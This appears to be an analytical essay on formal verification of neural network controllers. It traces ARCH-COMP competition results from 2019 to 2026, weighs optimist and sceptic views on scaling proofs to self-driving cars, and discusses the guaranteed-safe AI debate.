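A proof can help a developer with a regulator only if someone can produce one for a machine like those already on the road. Optimists think this is getting closer because verification tools improve every year. In *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) saw an "immense improvement" over the first five years of the yearly tool competition. Sceptics reply that the tools are improving on the same toy problems while commercial systems grow. This view has no single advocate among the people who build the tools, but much of the evidence for it comes from their own reports.

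### The competition from 2019 to 2026

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the first competition for neural network controllers. Three tools attempted five problems, and no plant model had more than six state variables. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) introduced an airplane model with 12 state variables, and the largest model has had 12 ever since.

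| Year | Tools | Benchmarks | Largest state dimension | Most control steps | Upper limit on network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 50, without cart-pole | 1,000 neurons, 5 hidden layers |
| 2020 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 50 | Same |
| 2021 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 50 | Same |
| 2022 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 50 | Same |
| 2023 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 50 | Same |
| 2024 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 500 | Same |
| 2025 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 500 | Same |
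| 2026 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 500 | Same |

The horizon is the only measure of scale that has grown since 2020. In 2019 the organisers already had a cart-pole problem that required 12 seconds of balancing, but the best tool covered only half a second. Even that took about 26 hours to compute, because the controller could only push at full force to the left or right and the number of possible command sequences grew exponentially. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different cart-pole problem with 500 control steps. That year only GoTube, a statistical tool, could verify it, with 90% confidence. In 2026 CORA proved it in under four minutes, though only for the small part of the initial set described earlier.

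Network size has barely grown. The largest network in 2019 had 500 neurons, and the one for spacecraft docking, which joined the competition in 2022, has 512. In *ARCH-COMP21 AINNCS*, Johnson (2021) announced a plan to use more complex networks and plant models in later years, but the limits in the table still apply. The organisers also planned every year from 2020 to 2024 to add hybrid plants, but the 2026 competition has none. Hybrid plants are machines that switch between different kinds of motion, as a drone does when it touches the ground.

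### The same problems, faster

The tools have improved on fixed problems. *ARCH-COMP22 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez, 2022) reports that CORA's proof for the quadrotor took about 3,940 seconds in 2022 on its developers' own computer. On the competition's shared server, the proof took 358 seconds in 2023 and 33 in 2026.

JuliaReach has taken part every year since 2021, so its times show the trend on individual problems. The table gives them in seconds. The 2021 and 2022 times come from the developers' own computers.

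| Problem | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, first network | 2,040 | 2,040 | 1,491 | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 100 | 93 | 61 | 37 | 16 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 46 (violation) | 11 (violation) | 5 (violation) | 1,520 | 2,400 | 825 |

Sasaki and colleagues call JuliaReach's latest gains the most notable change of 2026. Its proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes, down from 40 a year earlier. Part of this gain is probably speed regained after changes to the compiler for the Julia programming language slowed the older code. The same proof took 25 minutes in 2024, so it became 1.8 times as fast over two years, compared with 2.9 times over the last year.

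The largest drop for TORA, between 2023 and 2024, came when JuliaReach's developers relaxed a numerical tolerance from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.03 and used shorter polynomials. The proof is still valid because the tool adds the resulting error to its computed set, but some of the gain came from tuning. In 2026 JuliaReach still had to cut the initial set into 240 boxes, as it did in 2021.

The double pendulum verification problem took much longer to resolve in 2024 because the organisers loosened its specification. The controller violated the old limits, which a tool could show with a single bad run. It meets the new limits, but proving this requires covering every starting state, which took JuliaReach about 300 times as long.

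The success rates that optimists cite appear to count violations as successes. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the tools verified 60% of problems in 2021, 75% in 2022 and 78.3% in 2023. In 2023, for example, JuliaReach settled eight benchmarks, four with a proof and four with a violation. Finding a violation is useful to a developer, but it is usually much easier than proving that none exists.

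Another measure of coverage is the number of benchmarks that at least one tool settled for the full initial set. This was nine of ten in 2022 and 2023, and ten of twelve in 2026. The tools have therefore kept up with a slightly harder set of problems, but the share they settle has not risen.

One of the ten, the collision avoidance problem VerticalCAS, counts only in a simplified form. In the full problem, the pilot may respond to an instruction with any of several accelerations. The 2026 tools cover only the cases where the pilot always picks the middle one or always picks the worst. VenMAS, which competed in 2020, covered every permitted choice, but it no longer takes part, and neither do any of the three tools from 2019.

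JuliaReach's partial proofs have expanded for spacecraft docking but not for the quadrotor. For docking, it could handle about one part in 254,000 of the initial set in 2022 and 2023, a quarter of it in 2024, and no more than that in 2026. For the quadrotor, it could prove safety for the same trillionth of the initial set in 2022 and 2026.

### How far speed alone can reach

CORA's time for the quadrotor fell by a factor of 10.7 between 2023 and 2026, so its speed doubled about every ten and a half months. The robotaxi at a junction with 20 other road users needs 84 state variables, 72 more than the quadrotor. How long it would take to close this gap depends almost entirely on how the cost grows with dimension:

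| Assumption about cost | Extra work for 84 variables | Time to make up for it at CORA's recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each added variable | 2⁷² ≈ 5 × 10²¹ times | 63 years |
| Grows with the cube of the dimension | 7³ = 343 times | 7 years |

The first row is for a tool that has to split every variable's range in two. The second is for a tool that never has to split, like CORA on the quadrotor. If the second row applied to traffic, a proof with 84 variables would take only about three hours today.

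Sceptics are right that faster computation is not enough, as the docking problem shows. It has only four state variables, and CORA finishes its calculation in 95 seconds, but the set it computes is too loose to prove anything. The optimists' case depends on methods that keep these sets tight as the surroundings become more complicated, and the competition results give little evidence of progress on this since 2024.

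### Does the competition understate progress?

Sasaki and colleagues reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025 and found the set of solved problems "essentially unchanged". In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had also reused the 2024 benchmarks and found comparable results. The organisers have good reason to keep the same problems, since several remain open and reusing them allows comparison between years.

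Research has also advanced outside the competition, but neither of the two results below makes the surroundings more like a street. In the emergency braking problem with camera images, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% in 2024 to zero two years later. This was a large improvement on a hard problem, but the problem still had only two state variables and one stationary obstacle. Harapanahalli and Coogan's invariant sets scale to more than 50 state variables but cannot surround an obstacle.

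The small size of the competition's networks is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks "fairly simple", but the people who propose the benchmarks choose their size. CROWN-Reach's developers say their method for bounding networks can scale to very large ones, and CLIPPER never needed to split a neuron. The tools may be able to handle much larger controllers than the competition contains, but the competition cannot test this until someone adds one.

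Software maintenance is a separate obstacle. JuliaReach's developers had to rework their libraries partly because the programming language they rely on had changed. A manufacturer that submits a proof to a regulator would need the verification tool to keep working for as long as the manufacturer updates the vehicle's software.

### Avoiding the large network

Commercial driving networks have grown, while those used in the verification competition have not. Tesla's, for example, grew roughly thirtyfold between versions 12 and 14. The gap between research and deployment is therefore widening for proofs that cover the driving network itself.

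One response is to train networks that are easier to verify. Johnson and colleagues describe how the ReachNN\* team did this in 2020. The tool could not handle the original cruise control network, because the reachable set became extremely large within ten steps. The team trained a second network to imitate the first but react less sharply to changes in its input, and proved the specification for it in 529 seconds. In 2026 all four tools proved the same specification for a network of the original design in at most 3.2 seconds, so better tools made the special training unnecessary for this problem.

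Training for verification still helps a great deal on the navigation benchmark, so the optimists' premise is sound for small controllers. The premise has less support for large controllers, since the most accurate network in the camera benchmark was also the hardest to verify.

The other response is to verify only a monitor and its fallback manoeuvre, as both Hobbs et al. and Pek and Althoff propose. This approach gives the optimists their best-supported premise, because monitors with safety proofs have already worked on a full-size car and a fighter jet. Sceptics reply that those tests show only that a monitor can brake or turn away in time, not that it would recognise a closed lane.

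### AI-written proofs

AI systems now write very large mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so an AI-written proof that passes is as trustworthy as a human one. This could make verification much faster, but only where writing proofs takes most of the time.

Most of the human work with the competition's tools is tuning. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that developers adjust many settings by hand for each problem, which takes time and expert knowledge. For instance, they must decide how finely to divide each variable's range. An AI agent could try thousands of combinations. A poor choice would usually only waste time, since a sound tool returns an inconclusive result when its sets are too loose.

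AI could be used more directly with theorem provers. Prebet and colleagues proved their highway model safe in KeYmaera X, and Daggitt and colleagues completed their proof in four proof assistants. An AI could write such proofs for more complicated models, with several lanes or a curved road. It could also suggest invariant sets, which are hard to find but easier to check. None of the controller proofs described so far is presented as the work of an AI, so any reduction in effort is still only a possibility.

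The competition's tools have failed to prove the spacecraft docking problem in full since 2022. It would be a good test for an AI, which might find an argument that the standard methods miss.

A prover cannot prove a false safety claim, and the claim was false for both of Prebet and colleagues' trained networks. An AI could have found the networks' unsafe choices sooner, but the developers would still have needed a better network. A proof also cannot reveal a mismatch between its model and the machine, like the one the same project found in the simulator's "brake" action.

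### Errors in the statement to be proved

Even small specifications can contain mistakes. In VerticalCAS, τ is the number of seconds until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. Johnson and colleagues correctly subtract one from τ each second. Sasaki and colleagues also describe τ as decreasing, but their printed equation adds one. CORA's plots show τ decreasing, so the misprint probably did not affect its results. But a prover given the printed equation would analyse two aircraft whose loss of horizontal separation moves further into the future every second.

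Both reports also list instructions to climb at "at least 1500 ft/s", which is 457 m/s, faster than the speed of sound. Real collision avoidance systems give these instructions in feet per minute. Someone who knows aircraft can spot the error immediately, but a proof checker would accept the number.

Sasaki and colleagues note that the competition still distributes its specifications as plain text, and suggest a standard format. This would remove ambiguities and let software check that every variable has a definition. If the format included units, software could also catch some inconsistent ones, but it could not check whether a climb rate is sensible.

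For road vehicles, rules missing from a specification are a more serious problem than rules written incorrectly. A much faster verifier would not have added a missing rule about closed freeway lanes. Optimists can point to RSS and rulebooks, which show that engineers can specify some important duties precisely. An AI could also propose situations that people had overlooked, but someone would still have to decide what the vehicle should do in each one, and Waymo's recalls show how often new ones arise. The sceptics' best-supported premise is that specifications are incomplete.

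### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

The same disagreement runs through a wider debate about AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
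- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

These are the ingredients of a closed-loop proof, with the plant model and the environment combined into the world model. Some of the co-authors also work on robots. Clark Barrett helped develop CLIPPER, and Sanjit Seshia co-wrote the study of Scenic and rulebooks discussed earlier. The proposal extends far beyond robots to AI systems that could affect society as a whole. Verified controllers are an early test of whether the approach works for systems that act in the physical world.

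In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs concern symbols in a computer, so they can at best give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. He adds that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the world completely enough to set up such a model. He also doubts that advances in AI will improve these models in time.

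In the F1/10 experiments, verified networks crashed the car in the unmodified hallway even though the proofs were correct. The crashes happened because the world model left out reflections.

His point about short periods is weaker for robots, since a proof based on an invariant set has no time limit. A proof can also allow for bounded sensor error, so it doesn't need exact measurements. Recent AI-written proofs make it more plausible that AI can help with the deductions, but they don't address his objection about models. Engineers have to find out how physical things behave, such as a worn tyre on a wet road, while in pure mathematics the definitions are given.

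In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), David Manheim argues that formal methods could provide useful guarantees for self-driving cars, as long as everyone accepts that the guarantees depend on stated assumptions. He does not claim that formal methods can make AI safe in general. Developers would start with verified basic software, add sensors with known failure rates, and then prove that the car's driving follows a formal model of safe behaviour. "Safe" would mean that the car does not cause crashes, since no controller can prevent another driver from hitting a stationary car. RSS uses much the same definition.

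This resembles a safety case in which proofs support some claims and measurements support the rest. Many of its parts, including the braking formulas and the monitors, already exist separately. The weakest part is the failure rate of perception. Engineers can measure how often a lidar unit breaks down, but a network can misread an unfamiliar scene even when the sensor works.

Redundancy helps only if the failures are independent. Suppose two systems each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. If 1% of each system's misses come from a shared cause, such as an object that neither network saw in training, both miss about 11 in a million. Engineers would need millions of test encounters to measure that combined failure rate.

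Dickson and Manheim disagree more about whether a conditional guarantee is worth having than about what a proof establishes. For robots, the value of such a guarantee depends on how well someone can check its conditions. A pavement robot's operator can measure its braking and limit its speed, so a proof that it stops in time is useful even though the operator needs separate evidence that detection works. A freeway car's guarantee depends on the car recognising every kind of lane closure and on how the drivers behind it will react, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check either.
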